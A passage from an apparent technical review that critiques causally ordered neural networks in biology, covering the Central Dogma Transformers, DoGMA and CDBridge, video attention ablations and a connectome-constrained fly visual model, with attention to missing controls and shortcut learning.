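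The simulation also reproduced the ambiguity of the chain X → M → Y. The sign of a unit's correlation flipped at random between training runs while its strength stayed about the same, so a high value in the sucrose unit can mean a lot of sucrose or very little.

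## Transformers that follow DNA to RNA to protein

The network in Nobuyuki Ota's *Central Dogma Transformer* (2026) sends information in causal order, from DNA to RNA to protein, unlike most of the pathway networks. Ota, an independent researcher in California, had presented two more versions by March 2026, in *Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) and *Central Dogma Transformer III* (Ota, 2026). Ota treats prediction mainly as a way to produce a set of attention maps, each of which should correspond to one biological process.

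### The biology behind the order

Transcription is the step from DNA to RNA, and translation is the step from RNA to protein. How much RNA a cell makes from a gene depends on regulatory DNA, such as the promoter at the start of the gene and enhancers that can lie hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away. Transcription factors are proteins that act by binding to this DNA. Another protein, CTCF, binds at tens of thousands of places in the genome and helps fold the DNA into loops, which can bring an enhancer close to a distant gene.

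According to *Generalising the Central Dogma as a cross-hierarchical principle of biology* (2025), Francis Crick's central dogma is that information passed into protein cannot flow back out, and it does not rule out copying RNA back into DNA. It also allows a protein to switch a gene on, since the protein changes how much RNA the cell makes, not the sequence of the DNA. A network in which proteins never affect genes therefore assumes more than the central dogma does.

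All three versions learn from experiments on K562, a human leukaemia cell line. The experimenters silenced a chosen stretch of DNA with CRISPR interference and measured the RNA in each cell. The networks predict how gene activity changed.

### How the one-way attention works

Version I represents the DNA around the silenced site as 896 positions of 128 letters each, which cover about 57,000 letters on either side. It also has one vector for the RNA of each of 2,360 genes and one for each gene's protein. Tokens of the same type first exchange information with each other through self-attention. Two cross-attention steps then connect the types:

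R′ = R + Attention(queries from R, keys and values from D)

P′ = P + Attention(queries from P, keys and values from R′)

Here D, R and P are the lists of vectors for DNA positions, RNA and proteins. The DNA vectors change the RNA vectors, which change the protein vectors. The model has no connections in the reverse direction, so this order is a hard constraint.

Because genes are the queries, each row of the attention map shows how one gene's attention weights, which sum to one, are distributed over the 896 DNA positions. If DNA supplied the queries, each row would show how one position's weights are distributed over the genes. Ota points out that finding the positions that regulate a given gene would then take extra steps, and that a flow from RNA to DNA has no counterpart in transcription.

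Ota acknowledges the feedback from transcription factors to genes, but leaves it out to keep the maps readable. If attention ran in both directions, a high weight between a gene and a stretch of DNA could mean either that the DNA regulates the gene or that the gene's protein binds to the DNA. The data still contain the feedback's effects. When a transcription factor changes another gene's activity, the influence passes from RNA to protein to DNA and back to RNA. The network has no such loop, so it can represent the influence only as a direct link between two genes in the RNA self-attention. That link combines several steps that the diagram assigns to other layers.

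### Routes around the chain

The last stage of version I, which Ota calls the Virtual Cell Embedder, summarises D, R′ and P′ as one vector each and combines the three into a single vector for the prediction. DNA therefore influences the prediction directly, through RNA alone, and through RNA and then protein. Ota presents the direct route as an advantage because it preserves the original DNA information.

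The direct route complicates the interpretation of gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient for a DNA position is a sum:

total gradient = direct part + part through RNA + part through RNA and protein

Ota's paper calls the method "reverse Central Dogma tracing". The paper's printed formula contains only the last of the three parts, but the actual calculation includes all three. A DNA position can therefore have a large gradient even if none of its influence passes through the RNA or protein layers.

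Later versions still let DNA information bypass the RNA vectors. Version II drops the protein layer and gives the embedder both D and R′. Ota withholds the earlier RNA vectors from the embedder, reasoning that they would let the model skip the cross-attention, but the direct DNA input also lets the model skip it. In version III, the protein stage receives version II's combined summary of DNA and RNA, so DNA can affect the protein predictions without passing through any RNA vector.

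### Attention and gradients in version I

Version I predicts how much silencing an enhancer changes the activity of one gene. It was trained on 4,605 enhancer–gene pairs and tested on 996 pairs whose enhancers were not in the training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.503 with the measured effects, which means they account for about a quarter of the variance. Ota describes this as 63% of a theoretical ceiling of 0.797, the correlation between two laboratories' measurements of average gene activity in K562 cells. That correlation does not set a ceiling for this task, because the model predicts enhancer effects rather than average activity.

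The attention maps were nearly useless for telling genes or enhancers apart. Ota took the RNA and protein vectors from other pretrained networks and used the same ones for every sample, so little in the queries distinguished one case from another. In the DNA-to-RNA map, the profiles of different genes had correlations above 0.99. The weights were also almost equal across positions, and Ota had to sharpen them artificially to show a peak in a case study.

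Ota nonetheless reports that, across 100 samples, the attention peaks lay an average of 30,000 letters from the enhancer, with 82% within 50,000. The paper calls this consistent with typical distances between enhancers and promoters. But random positions in the same window would lie about 29,000 letters away on average, with 87% within 50,000, so the reported distances are what one would expect by chance.

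In the same network, an average of only 2.2 of the 20 positions with the highest attention were also among the 20 with the largest gradients. Chance would give about 0.45, so the two methods are related, but relying on one would miss most of the positions the other ranks highest.

Machine-learning researchers have argued about this problem since 2019. In Ota's summary, "Attention is not Explanation" argued that attention weights do not reliably indicate which inputs matter, and "Attention is not not Explanation" replied that this depends on the architecture and the task. A position can receive 90% of the attention and have no effect on the output if later layers do not use what it supplies. Ota recommends attention for exploring what the network takes into account and gradients for finding what drives a prediction. This gives gradients the stronger claim to faithfulness, although they describe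 only small changes around one input.

The case study shows how hard it is to choose between attention and gradients on biological evidence. Ota picked the enhancer with the strongest effect in the test set, which regulates the gene FNDC5 from 726,000 letters away. Attention peaked 47,400 letters to one side of the enhancer, and the gradient peaked 56,700 letters to the other side, at a known CTCF site. Hi-C, a technique that measures which parts of the DNA touch each other, showed contact between the enhancer and FNDC5. Ota takes this as support for the gradient peak. But the attention peak also lies at a known CTCF site, and the contact that Hi-C detected did not involve either peak. The gradient peak is also only about 600 letters from the edge of the window, so it could be an edge effect. Ota cautions that this is a single case and that only an experiment on the CTCF site could establish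 its role.

### Version II and the choice of genes

Version II replaces the fixed RNA vectors with each cell's measured gene activity, so the queries can vary from cell to cell. It predicts the change in 2,361 genes at once. Ota trained it on 13,620 cells and tested it on 2,037 cells in which the experimenters had silenced one of five other genes. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.64 for individual cells. When Ota first averaged the cells for each silenced gene, the correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.84.

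The RNA self-attention also picked out known targets of GFI1B, one of the five test genes, 6.6 times as often as expected by chance. Training had included no cells with GFI1B silenced, so this is evidence that the network learned which genes vary together. The result does not support the DNA-to-RNA order, because RNA self-attention lets every gene draw on every other and has no built-in direction.

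Ota also reports that two "independent" attention mechanisms converged on a group of genes for processing RNA. The cross-attention group contained 165 genes, and 132 of them were also in the RNA self-attention group of 679, compared with about 47 expected by chance. However, the cross-attention takes its queries from the output of the RNA self-attention, so some agreement was already likely.

An earlier attempt with 9,335 genes failed. The correlation reached only 0.37, and attention spread almost evenly instead of forming groups of genes. Ota then reduced the set to 2,361 genes, keeping only those that a second laboratory had also detected in K562 cells, plus GFI1B. Ota attributes the improvement to cleaner data, which is plausible, but the network also had only a quarter as many genes to represent. Testing a random selection of 2,361 genes would have separated the two explanations. The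 DNA-to-RNA order was the same in both attempts, but it produced a readable map only after the data changed.

### CTCF sites as a test of the maps

The strongest evidence for the DNA maps comes from comparing them with known CTCF sites. For each of 28 genes, Ota took the 10% of DNA positions that received the most attention and calculated the share of CTCF sites in the window that fell there. The enrichment is that share divided by 10%, so its maximum is 10. For example, if three of four sites fall in the top 10%, the enrichment is 75% / 10% = 7.5. The average was 7.67, and none of 1,000 random selections of positions produced a value that high.

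Ota's comparison of the maps with random positions is weak. The DNA vectors come from Enformer, a network that other researchers had already trained to predict thousands of regulatory measurements from DNA sequence, including CTCF binding. The locations of CTCF sites were therefore probably easy to read from the input before Ota's training began. Ota did not run the same test on the raw Enformer vectors or on version II with untrained weights, which would show what the training added.

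Ota replies that a trained projection and two trained self-attention layers transform the Enformer vectors before the cross-attention uses them. Enformer produces the same vectors for every cell type, whereas these layers were trained on data from K562 cells. Training could therefore have added something, but the reply doesn't include a measurement of how much. Ota had already acknowledged that, for the CTCF site in the FNDC5 case, the contributions of Enformer and the new training had not been separated.

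In version III, Ota used Hi-C to check whether attention to CTCF sites means attention to the right DNA for 25 genes. The 20 positions with the most attention touched the gene's promoter 1.30 times as often as random positions did, and the ratio was above 1 for 16 of the 25 genes. The evidence is modest, since one statistical test gave P = 0.020 but a permutation test gave P = 0.088.

The two tests can disagree about the same gene. For CD19, all four CTCF sites were in the top tenth, which gives the maximum enrichment of 10, yet the high-attention positions touched the promoter only a third as often as random ones. Ota highlights CD55, where the map covers three of the four CTCF sites and the fourth lacks strong contact with the promoter. But CD55 had the highest contact ratio of all 25 genes, so it is not representative. High enrichment shows that attention is concentrated on CTCF sites,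 which are common and have a recognisable sequence, but not that it is concentrated on the DNA that regulates the gene.

### The answer is partly in the input

A more serious problem affects the accuracy figures. For gene g in a given cell, version II has to predict

y = log₂((x + 1) / (m + 1)) = log₂(x + 1) − log₂(m + 1)

where x is the gene's measured activity in that cell and m is its average activity in unperturbed cells. The network receives ln(x + 1) for the same gene in the same cell, after the experimenters have silenced the target. Since log₂(x + 1) is just ln(x + 1) divided by ln 2, the correct answer is the input times 1.44, minus a constant for each gene.

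For example, if x = 7 and m = 3, the answer is log₂(8/4) = 1. The network receives ln 8 = 2.08. Multiplying by 1.44 gives 3, and subtracting the constant log₂ 4 = 2 gives 1. A network that did this for every gene would be right for any silenced gene, including the five it had never seen, without using DNA or any relationship between genes.

Ota gives three reasons for rejecting the objection that the network may simply reconstruct its input: activity levels and changes in activity are different quantities, the network never receives the unperturbed average, and the same cell yields different predictions with different DNA. But the average is the same for every cell, and Ota writes, in describing the training, that the network stores it in its parameters. The third reason shows that DNA affects the predictions, but does not show that they depend on it heavily.

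Version II cannot copy everything, because it compresses the RNA vectors of all 2,361 genes into one vector of 512 numbers. It would have to keep the main patterns and lose the rest, which may be why the correlation for single cells is no higher than 0.64. The correlation on training data was almost the same, at 0.65. Copying would also explain this small gap, because the rule for copying is the same in training and test cells. Ota instead attributes the gap to the match between the wiring and biology.

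A result from version III makes copying hard to dismiss. The experimenters had silenced CD52 in 131 test cells. Ota reports that the predicted and measured changes in CD52's RNA have a correlation of 0.952 across these cells. All 131 cells have the same DNA input, and the RNA part of the network receives only DNA and RNA, so the differences between its predictions for these cells must come from their measured RNA, which includes CD52's.

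The formula creates a second shortcut, which needs no information about the individual cell. Suppose a gene has activity 0 in half of the unperturbed cells and 6 in the other half, so that m = 3. The formula gives −2 for the first half and 0.81 for the second, an average of about −0.6, although nothing has happened to these cells. This offset varies from gene to gene, depending on how unevenly the gene is active across cells, and it appears whichever gene the experimenters silence. A table of each gene's average change in the training cells could therefore do well on the averaged test, where version II scored 0.84.

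This also casts doubt on the noise limit that Ota gives for that score. Effects measured in two laboratories' experiments had a correlation of about 0.79. The network was able to exceed that because its inputs and targets came from the same cells in the same experiment.

### Simulated knockdown and gradients

Silencing a gene inside the network is the most direct test of whether the network learned how genes influence each other. Ota set a gene's activity to zero in the input and compared the predicted changes with those in the real experiment. The correlation was about 0.07. Ota attributes the low correlation to zero activity being far outside the training data. That may be part of the reason, although single-cell measurements usually contain many zeros.

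Gradients did far better. For each input gene, Ota averaged the absolute size of its gradient over 100 predicted genes and compared this score with how much the input gene had changed in the experiment. The mean correlation across the five test genes was 0.82. Ota argues that the training objective does not require this agreement, so the network must have learned that strongly affected genes also tend to influence others.

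The agreement may come from the way the score is built. Ota chose the 100 predicted genes because they had changed most in the experiment. In a network that only copied each gene's input to its own output, those 100 genes would have a positive score and the other 2,261 would have a score of zero. The score would correlate with the measured changes even though no gene influenced any other. The measured change is also inflated for noisy genes, because it averages absolute values over cells. A gene that rises by 1 in half the cells and falls by 1 in the other half counts as having changed by 1.

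Copying would also explain the failed knockdown. In a network that copies, setting one gene to zero changes only the prediction for that gene, so the result has almost no correlation with the real effects. This doesn't prove that version II mainly copies. A researcher could test that by giving the network the wrong stretch of DNA and measuring how far the accuracy falls, or by giving it the activity of unperturbed cells and having it predict the change that silencing a gene would cause. The second test is also close to what a biologist would want from the model.

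### Adding proteins in version III

Version III adds 189 cell-surface proteins, 65 of which K562 cells make in detectable amounts. It keeps version II as a first stage, which Ota compares to the cell's nucleus, and adds a second stage for the cytosol, where translation occurs. In the second stage, protein vectors query RNA vectors. Training minimises the RNA error plus 0.1 times the protein error. The mean correlation after averaging over cells was 0.843 for RNA and 0.969 for the 65 proteins.

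The protein result has the same weakness as the RNA results, because the network receives each cell's measured protein levels and predicts their difference from the unperturbed average. The paper's medical example, silencing CD52, the target of the drug alemtuzumab, has this weakness too. Ota reports that the network predicted the right direction of change for all 29 proteins that changed noticeably, but it was not forecasting these changes, since its input included those proteins' measured levels.

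Ota also calculated gradients using only unperturbed cells, which would avoid the problem. These gradients had a correlation of 0.939 with those from perturbed cells, and Ota concludes that the method can screen new drug targets without new experiments. But both sets of gradients come from the same network. Agreement with the measured protein levels was less complete. For the protein TFRC, the gradient indicated a decrease, but the measured level rose.

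Ota compared the two-stage network with five networks that combined DNA, RNA and protein in one stage. The best of the five reached a correlation of 0.37 for RNA in single cells, against 0.64 for the two-stage network. Ota concludes that the network's design has to follow the organisation of the cell.

The comparison does not support that conclusion because, as Ota notes, the networks did not start with the same trained weights. The two-stage network started with all of version II's weights. The one-stage networks could load most of them, but the layer that combines the data types had to start from random values because it now had three inputs instead of two. Version II had needed more than 500 passes through the data to reach 0.57 from scratch, and none of the one-stage networks trained for that long. The experiment therefore shows the value of pretrained weights but provides little evidence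 about the cell's nucleus and cytosol.

A fairer comparison would have been easy to set up. The enlarged layer could have kept the old weights for the DNA and RNA inputs and started with zero weights for the new protein input, so the one-stage network would have begun with exactly version II's RNA predictions. Training both designs from scratch for equally long would also have worked.

### What sharpened the DNA maps

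Ota finds it surprising that adding proteins improved the DNA maps. The paper reports that CTCF enrichment rose 30%, from 6.6 in version II to 8.59 in version III. Ota proposes that corrections from the protein error pass back through the RNA layers to the cross-attention, which then concentrates on DNA that matters for proteins.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The paper identifies 6.6 only as version II's figure, but version II's own paper reports 7.67, which would make the increase 12%. The averages may also cover slightly different genes, because version III excludes one that has no CTCF sites. The remaining 27 genes have two to nine sites each, so a single site can move a gene's enrichment from 5 to 10.

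The gain in RNA accuracy has a similar problem. Ota reports a rise from 0.804 to 0.843, but 0.804 is the score of the particular trained copy of version II that supplied the weights. The published score of version II was already 0.84, so two copies of the same design differed by almost as much as the gain that Ota attributes to the proteins.

Version III also had a further round of training, which used only cells in which the experimenters had silenced the start of a gene, as in all the test cells. Just under half of version II's training cells were of this kind. Continuing version II's training on the same cells for equally long, without the protein error, would show what the proteins contributed. Even if Ota's explanation is right, the improvement came from changing the training objective, not the DNA-to-RNA wiring.

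### A network with the arrows reversed

None of the three papers reports a comparison with a model that reverses the DNA-to-RNA order or one that allows attention in both directions. These comparisons would serve the same purpose as shuffling the pathways in the cancer models, and without them the benefits of the causal order remain a hypothesis.

Ota gives two reasons why the existing evidence should be enough. The first is that the maps agree with external data. Besides the CTCF sites, Ota examines TFRC, the target of an antibody in clinical trials, and finds that the gradients match clinical or laboratory findings in five of ten functional categories. This agreement is a reason to take the maps seriously as a source of hypotheses, but it cannot show that the direction of attention produced them, because a network wired differently might produce maps that agree just as well.

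The second reason is that no existing method has both the same inputs and the same output, so Ota considers an accuracy comparison ill-posed. That is a fair reason not to rank the network against other published models, but it does not apply to a reversed version of the same network, which would have identical inputs, outputs and training data. In the reversed version, DNA positions would query the genes, and the embedder would receive the RNA vectors and the updated DNA vectors.

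Accuracy might well stay the same, given how much information can already bypass the cross-attention. The maps would be harder to compare because the reversed one has a row for each DNA position instead of each gene. A researcher can instead calculate gradients for DNA positions the same way in both networks and check which network's gradients better match the Hi-C contacts.

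## Directed attention in cancer data and video

Ota's Central Dogma Transformers have no connections from RNA back to DNA. In *DoGMA*, Ling, Pu and colleagues (2026) kept such connections but made them harder to use, and tried this design on tumour data. They also trained a version with ordinary two-way attention, a comparison missing from Ota's papers.

### A penalty on backward attention

DoGMA, released in August 2026, takes up to six kinds of data about a patient's tumour: mutations, DNA methylation, copy-number changes (extra or missing copies of genes), gene expression, protein levels and clinical information. It treats the first three as DNA and gene expression as RNA. For each kind of molecular data, a separately trained network compresses thousands of measurements into one vector of 256 numbers, which becomes a token. The attention map therefore has at most six rows and six columns,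 so it cannot show which mutation affects which gene.

When token i queries token j, the score is

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Bᵢⱼ

where Bᵢⱼ = A + Rᵢⱼ if information passing from j to i would run against the DNA–RNA–protein order, and Bᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise. A is a fixed negative number shared by all backward routes. R starts at zero, and training can adjust it separately for each pair of data types. Ling and colleagues tried −1 and −2 for A and settled on −1 for their survival model. With A = −1, a backward route that would otherwise share the weight equally with one favoured route gets 0.27 instead of 0.5.

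Training can cancel this penalty by raising R to 1, and if R rises above 1, the model favours the backward route. The bias therefore mainly changes where training starts.

The network also combines the tokens of all data types into one fused vector for its predictions, so DNA data can affect a prediction without passing through the RNA token. The fused vector also lets information flow from effects back to causes. DoGMA can infer mutations in cancer-driving genes from the other data with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for TMO-Net, an earlier cancer model. Ling and colleagues see this result as support for a directional prior, but the task runs in the opposite direction to that prior. Pretraining also rewards this kind of inference directly, because the network has to reconstruct every data type, including mutations, from the fused vector.

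### The missing fourth cell

Training has three stages. The first produces the compressed vectors. In the second, the whole network learns to fill in hidden parts of the data and to reconstruct each data type from the fused vector, using data from tumours of 32 cancer types in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). This stage included no protein data, so the network could not learn anything from it about the step from RNA to protein. The third stage adapts the network to a particular task.

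The main test of transfer used METABRIC, a separate collection of 1,689 breast cancer patients. The network learned four classification tasks on TCGA patients, such as identifying HER2-positive tumours, and was then tested on METABRIC patients. This test also used no protein data, only mutations, copy-number changes and gene expression. The full model's average accuracy was 0.9550, compared with 0.8900 without the second stage of training and 0.8950 with standard attention instead of directed attention.

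| | Without second-stage pretraining | With second-stage pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | not reported | 0.8950 |
| Directed attention | 0.8900 | 0.9550 |

Ling and colleagues attribute the gains to synergy between the bias and the pretraining, meaning that the two together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Checking this requires the empty cell. With pretraining, the bias adds 0.9550 − 0.8950 = 0.0600. Without pretraining, it adds 0.8900 − z, where z is the unknown accuracy. The interaction is the difference between these two gains:

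0.0600 − (0.8900 − z) = z − 0.8300

If z were 0.88, the bias would add 0.01 without pretraining, and the interaction would be 0.05, which is strong synergy. If z were 0.83, the bias would add 0.06 with or without pretraining, and there would be no synergy. If z were 0.80, the interaction would be negative. One more training run would have given the value of z. Synergy is plausible, since the other published models that Ling and colleagues trained without pretraining all scored above 0.91, but those models differ from DoGMA in many other ways.

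The three known cells also have problems. The model without second-stage pretraining used a learning rate ten times higher than the pretrained ones on this task, which may have contributed to its lower score. The higher rate is defensible because a network that starts from scratch has more to learn. A larger concern is that Ling and colleagues repeated only the final stage of training with different random seeds, always starting from the same pretrained weights. The reported spread of 0.004 for the full model therefore excludes variation between pretraining runs, which could be larger.

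The objective of reconstructing each data type from the fused vector matters about as much as the bias. Removing it cut METABRIC accuracy to 0.8811, slightly below that of the model with no second-stage pretraining.

The other two tests showed a similar pattern. Ling and colleagues scored predictions of survival in colorectal cancer with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Guessing would score about 0.5. The full model scored 0.7207, against 0.6708 without the second stage and 0.6710 with standard attention. In the other test, the full model correctly predicted whether a cancer had spread for 77 of 79 specimens, and the two reduced versions did so for 72 each.

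### What the directionality index measures

Ling and colleagues wanted to know whether the trained network really sends information in the intended direction. They added up the attention flow along routes that agree with the prior (F₊) and along backward routes (F₋), and defined the Dogma Directionality Index as

DDI = (F₊ − F₋) / (F₊ + F₋ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The index is 1 if all the flow agrees with the prior and −1 if all of it runs backwards. The full model scored 0.739, the model without second-stage pretraining 0.351, and the model with standard attention 0.265.

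A network with no preference among routes would score above zero on this index, because routes among the three kinds of DNA data also count as agreeing with the prior. With all five kinds of molecular data, there are 7 forward routes, 6 routes among DNA data and 7 backward routes, so equal flow along every route would give an index of (13 − 7)/20 = 0.30. The 0.265 for standard attention is close to that.

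The penalty can also produce a high index before any training. Suppose all scores start at zero and A = −1, which gives each backward route a relative weight of 0.37. Leaving aside clinical data, the flow after the softmax totals 3.09 along the 13 favoured routes and 0.68 along the backward routes. The index is then 0.64, most of the way to the full model's 0.739. A high index therefore mostly shows that the penalty's effect has persisted through training, and it is not good evidence that the network has learned the central dogma from the data.

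Training can undo much of the penalty's effect, however, as it did in the model without second-stage pretraining, which had the same bias but ended at 0.351. Pretraining seems to have preserved or strengthened the preference, which is the paper's best support for the idea that the bias and the objective work together.

Ling and colleagues also report that models with a higher index perform better. They compared only five versions, and the one without cross-data reconstruction is a clear exception. Its index was 0.499, well above that of standard attention, but its METABRIC accuracy was the lowest of the five.

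### Removing routes from the trained network

Attention weights may not reflect how a network makes its predictions, so Ling and colleagues also intervened on the trained network. They blocked one group of routes in every layer, without changing the network's weights, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Routes removed | Survival C-index | METABRIC accuracy | Metastasis accuracy |
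|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −0.1242 | −0.0206 | −0.0909 |
| Backward | +0.0010 | −0.0016 | −0.0606 |
| Random | −0.0055 | −0.0079 | −0.0606 |
| Each data type to itself | −0.0064 | −0.0190 | −0.0909 |

On the survival task, removing the forward routes left the model not much better than guessing, while removing the backward routes made no difference. This is much stronger evidence than the index provides that the network uses the forward routes for this task. The contrast is weaker on METABRIC, because blocking each token's attention to itself did almost as much damage as removing the forward routes. The metastasis figures correspond to 3 and 2 specimens out of 33, so forward and backward differ by one specimen.

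In a second test, Ling and colleagues blocked all routes between data types and then restored one group. Blocking every route lowered the survival C-index by 0.0979. The index was still 0.0828 below the intact model's after they restored the routes that agree with the prior, and 0.0916 below after they restored random routes. On METABRIC, restoring the routes that agree with the prior brought accuracy to within 0.0012 of the intact model's, and restoring random routes brought it to within 0.0055. Restoring only backward routes left it 0.0349 below. The group that agrees with the prior includes the routes among DNA data, so it can contain more routes than the backward group, which gives it an advantage unrelated to direction.

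The paper also presents the change in the index as evidence of rescue, but that change follows from how the index is defined. It is always 1 when only favoured routes are open and −1 when only backward routes are open.

Surprisingly, blocking only the forward routes hurt survival prediction more than blocking every route between data types did. This is probably because the softmax moves the forward routes' weight to the remaining routes, including backward ones that the network rarely used in training. Some of the damage may therefore come from giving the later layers unfamiliar inputs. Blocking the backward routes disturbs the network much less because they carried little weight.

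Even a clean knockout could show only what this network relies on. Ling and colleagues trained it with a penalty on backward routes, which encouraged it to put useful information on the forward ones. A network trained with the opposite penalty might come to depend on backward routes. Blocking those would then ruin its predictions, but that wouldn't be evidence that proteins make DNA.

A model with the reversed bias would be a better test. It would have the same pretraining, the same adjustable R and the same penalty on the same number of routes, but the penalized routes would be those from DNA to RNA and protein and from RNA to protein. If this model also reached about 0.955 on METABRIC, the benefit would come from making attention uneven or from the extra adjustable numbers, not from the biological direction. If it stayed near 0.895 over several pretraining runs, that would be good evidence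 that the direction matters. Ling and colleagues report no such model, although they had almost everything they needed to test one.

To connect the network with biology, Ling and colleagues also altered the data for one cancer gene at a time and listed the RNA or protein features whose reconstructed values changed most. For mutations in TP53, they cite earlier research that supports three of the top ten. But six of the ten also appear in the list for KRAS, and the gene KRT5 appears in the lists for four of the five genes they tested. The network may be picking out genes whose activity varies greatly between kinds of tumour, whichever gene is altered. Altering randomly chosen genes would show how often the same genes appear by chance. Ling and colleagues reasonably present the lists as hypotheses.

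### Two other models of genes and proteins

*Multimodal Latent Causal VAE for Joint Inference* describes CMC-VAE, a model that learns its causal graph from data, within limits set by prior biological knowledge. It compresses RNA and protein measurements from immune cells into hidden variables and learns which of these influence which, with separate tables for influence from RNA to protein and for feedback from protein to RNA. A linear decoder connects each hidden variable to measured genes and proteins, which makes the graph easier to read than if those connections passed through further nonlinear layers.

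The model was trained only on unperturbed cells and tested on experiments in which researchers had perturbed genes. Its AUC for predicting which proteins would respond was 0.612, against 0.534 for simple correlations between genes and proteins. The improvement on real interventions is encouraging, but 0.612 is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The simulated interventions also showed stronger effects in the expected direction, but prior knowledge constrained the graph, so some of that asymmetry may have been built in. Testing the same model with its RNA–protein constraints reversed would show how much the direction contributes to the 0.612.

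Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CDBridge*, also invoke the central dogma, but the attention in their first stage carries information the other way, from protein to DNA. They connect a pretrained DNA network to a pretrained protein network to predict how strongly a tissue expresses each form of a protein. In the first stage, the DNA tokens supply the queries, and a set of typical protein vectors supplies the keys and values. Adding the protein vectors raised the AUC for finding the protein-coding parts of the DNA from 0.882 to 0.993.

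For expression, adding the protein vectors raised R² only slightly, from 0.205 to 0.215, and adding information about the tissue then raised it to 0.387. Yu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model, but did not reverse which side queries the other. Their results therefore support combining DNA, protein and tissue data, but provide little evidence about the order.

CDBridge also has an interpretable feature. To shorten long DNA sequences, it merges similar tokens, and the tokens it leaves alone mostly lie in exons, the parts of a gene that the cell keeps in the final RNA. This match could easily come from labels used in training. Yu and colleagues stress that no exon labels guide the merging itself, but the same stage of training includes a loss that uses labels for each token to teach the network to mark coding regions.

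### Video, where the known order is time

In video, the direction of the causal order is clear, because later frames cannot cause earlier ones. A designer can build this order in with forward-only attention, which language models use to produce text. Many video generators are instead diffusion models with two-way attention. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, working on all the frames of a clip together. Two ablations from 2026 compared the designs directly, and forward-only attention did worse in both.

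*Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained forward-only and two-way models on about four million five-second clips. On VBench, a benchmark of visual quality and agreement with the text prompt, the forward-only model scored 71.14 and the two-way model 77.28. Both started from a network trained to generate still images, so the forward-only model wasn't held back by weights left over from an earlier two-way video model.

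The cause lay mostly in how the model generates video. During training, the model uses real earlier frames as its history. When it generates a clip, it uses its own earlier frames instead, and their errors carry over into later ones. Zheng and colleagues measured this by giving the same trained model different histories. With real history, image quality was 0.824 in the first chunk of frames and 0.822 in the twentieth. With the model's own output as history, it fell to 0.592.

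Their remedy makes the model predict each chunk twice. The first prediction ignores the earlier frames, and the second may only add a correction based on them. This discourages the model from copying from the past what it could work out from the current noisy frames and the prompt. Two-step prediction, together with a change in what the network predicts, raised the VBench score to 77.09. Encoding every frame separately raised it to 77.48. That is slightly above the two-way model, which had not received the same improvements. The result therefore shows that training can close the gap, but not that forward-only attention is better.

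In the other ablation, the starting weights may have mattered more. *Incantation* (Zhu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates video-game fights in response to written commands. In every version, the frame being generated could not influence past frames, but the versions differed in whether past frames could attend to each other in both directions. The Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is better when lower, was 245.1 with forward-only attention and 201.9 with two-way attention.

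Zhu and colleagues blame the starting weights, which came from Wan 2.2, a video model trained with two-way attention. Restricting such a model to attention backwards in time disrupts patterns it has already learned. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by training a model with one-way attention from other weights.

Unlike Ling and colleagues, they tested all four combinations of their two factors. The second factor was whether the command for the current moment could influence only the new frame or the past frames too. In the figures above, it could influence only the new frame. When it could influence all frames, two-way attention scored 197.1, but forward-only attention never trained stably and scored 1,157.9. Forward-only attention therefore scored 43 points worse in one setting and 961 points worse in the other, and no one could have predicted the larger gap from the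 other three results.

Changing the training helped here too. Zhu and colleagues trained a forward-only "student" to imitate their two-way model, then trained it further on its own generated frames. On footage from the game *Elden Ring*, the student had a better FVD than the two-way model (138.6 against 206.2) but followed commands slightly less accurately (90.4% against 93.2%).

Enforcing the correct causal order can reduce quality because effects carry information about their causes. If a ball lands on the left of the picture, an earlier frame should show it moving left, and a two-way model can adjust both frames together. *Unified Generative Video Compression with Autoregressive and Bidirectional Video Diffusion* (2026) found that two-way attention needed 29% or 61% fewer bits than forward-only attention for the same quality, depending on the quality measure, but processed 7 frames a second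 instead of 24. In *Can Video Diffusion Models Predict Past Frames?* (2026), training a model to generate clips backwards as well as forwards improved its forward clips. Forward-only attention does not always reduce quality, however. *LeVJEPA* (2026) trained networks to represent video instead of generating it. A simple classifier that used their representations to label still images was right 51.2% of the time with forward-only attention and 50.7% with two-way attention.

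A reversed-order control would also be easy to run on video, since a researcher only has to play the training clips backwards. Neither ablation includes one. They compare restricted with unrestricted attention, which shows how the restriction affects performance but not whether the true direction of time works better than the reverse.

VBench and FVD also measure the quality of the output, not how interpretable the network is. A forward-only mask does not make it any clearer what a frame's token contains. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) examined the attention heads in a video model, which are the parallel attention calculations within a layer. At the start of training, one head spread its attention almost evenly over all frames. By the end, it placed 76% of its weight on the frame it was updating. This pattern is easy to read, but the effect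 of removing ten heads with specialised patterns could not be distinguished from the effect of removing random heads. The available quality measures also respond to the amount of motion in a clip, so the experiment could not establish whether the readable heads matter.

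## A model of the fly's visual system wired by its connectome

Few of the cancer and cell models let researchers compare a named unit with measurements of the thing it is named after. The fruit fly's visual system makes this much easier, because neuroscientists have spent decades recording from identified types of neuron there. They also have its connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, made by imaging the tissue with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron. The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strongly a synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds.

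In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit's wiring and its task are together enough to predict what each neuron does. Unlike the order from DNA to protein, this wiring contains many loops, so the model simulates neural activity over time.

### From synapse counts to a trainable network

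The fly's eye has 700 to 900 facets, each with a column of neurons behind it, and the wiring is nearly the same in every column. Lappalainen and colleagues combined several partial reconstructions into one standard pattern and repeated it over 721 columns. The result has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. The voltage Vᵢ of neuron i follows

τ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V₀ + eᵢ + Σⱼ α · σ · Nᵢⱼ · f(Vⱼ)

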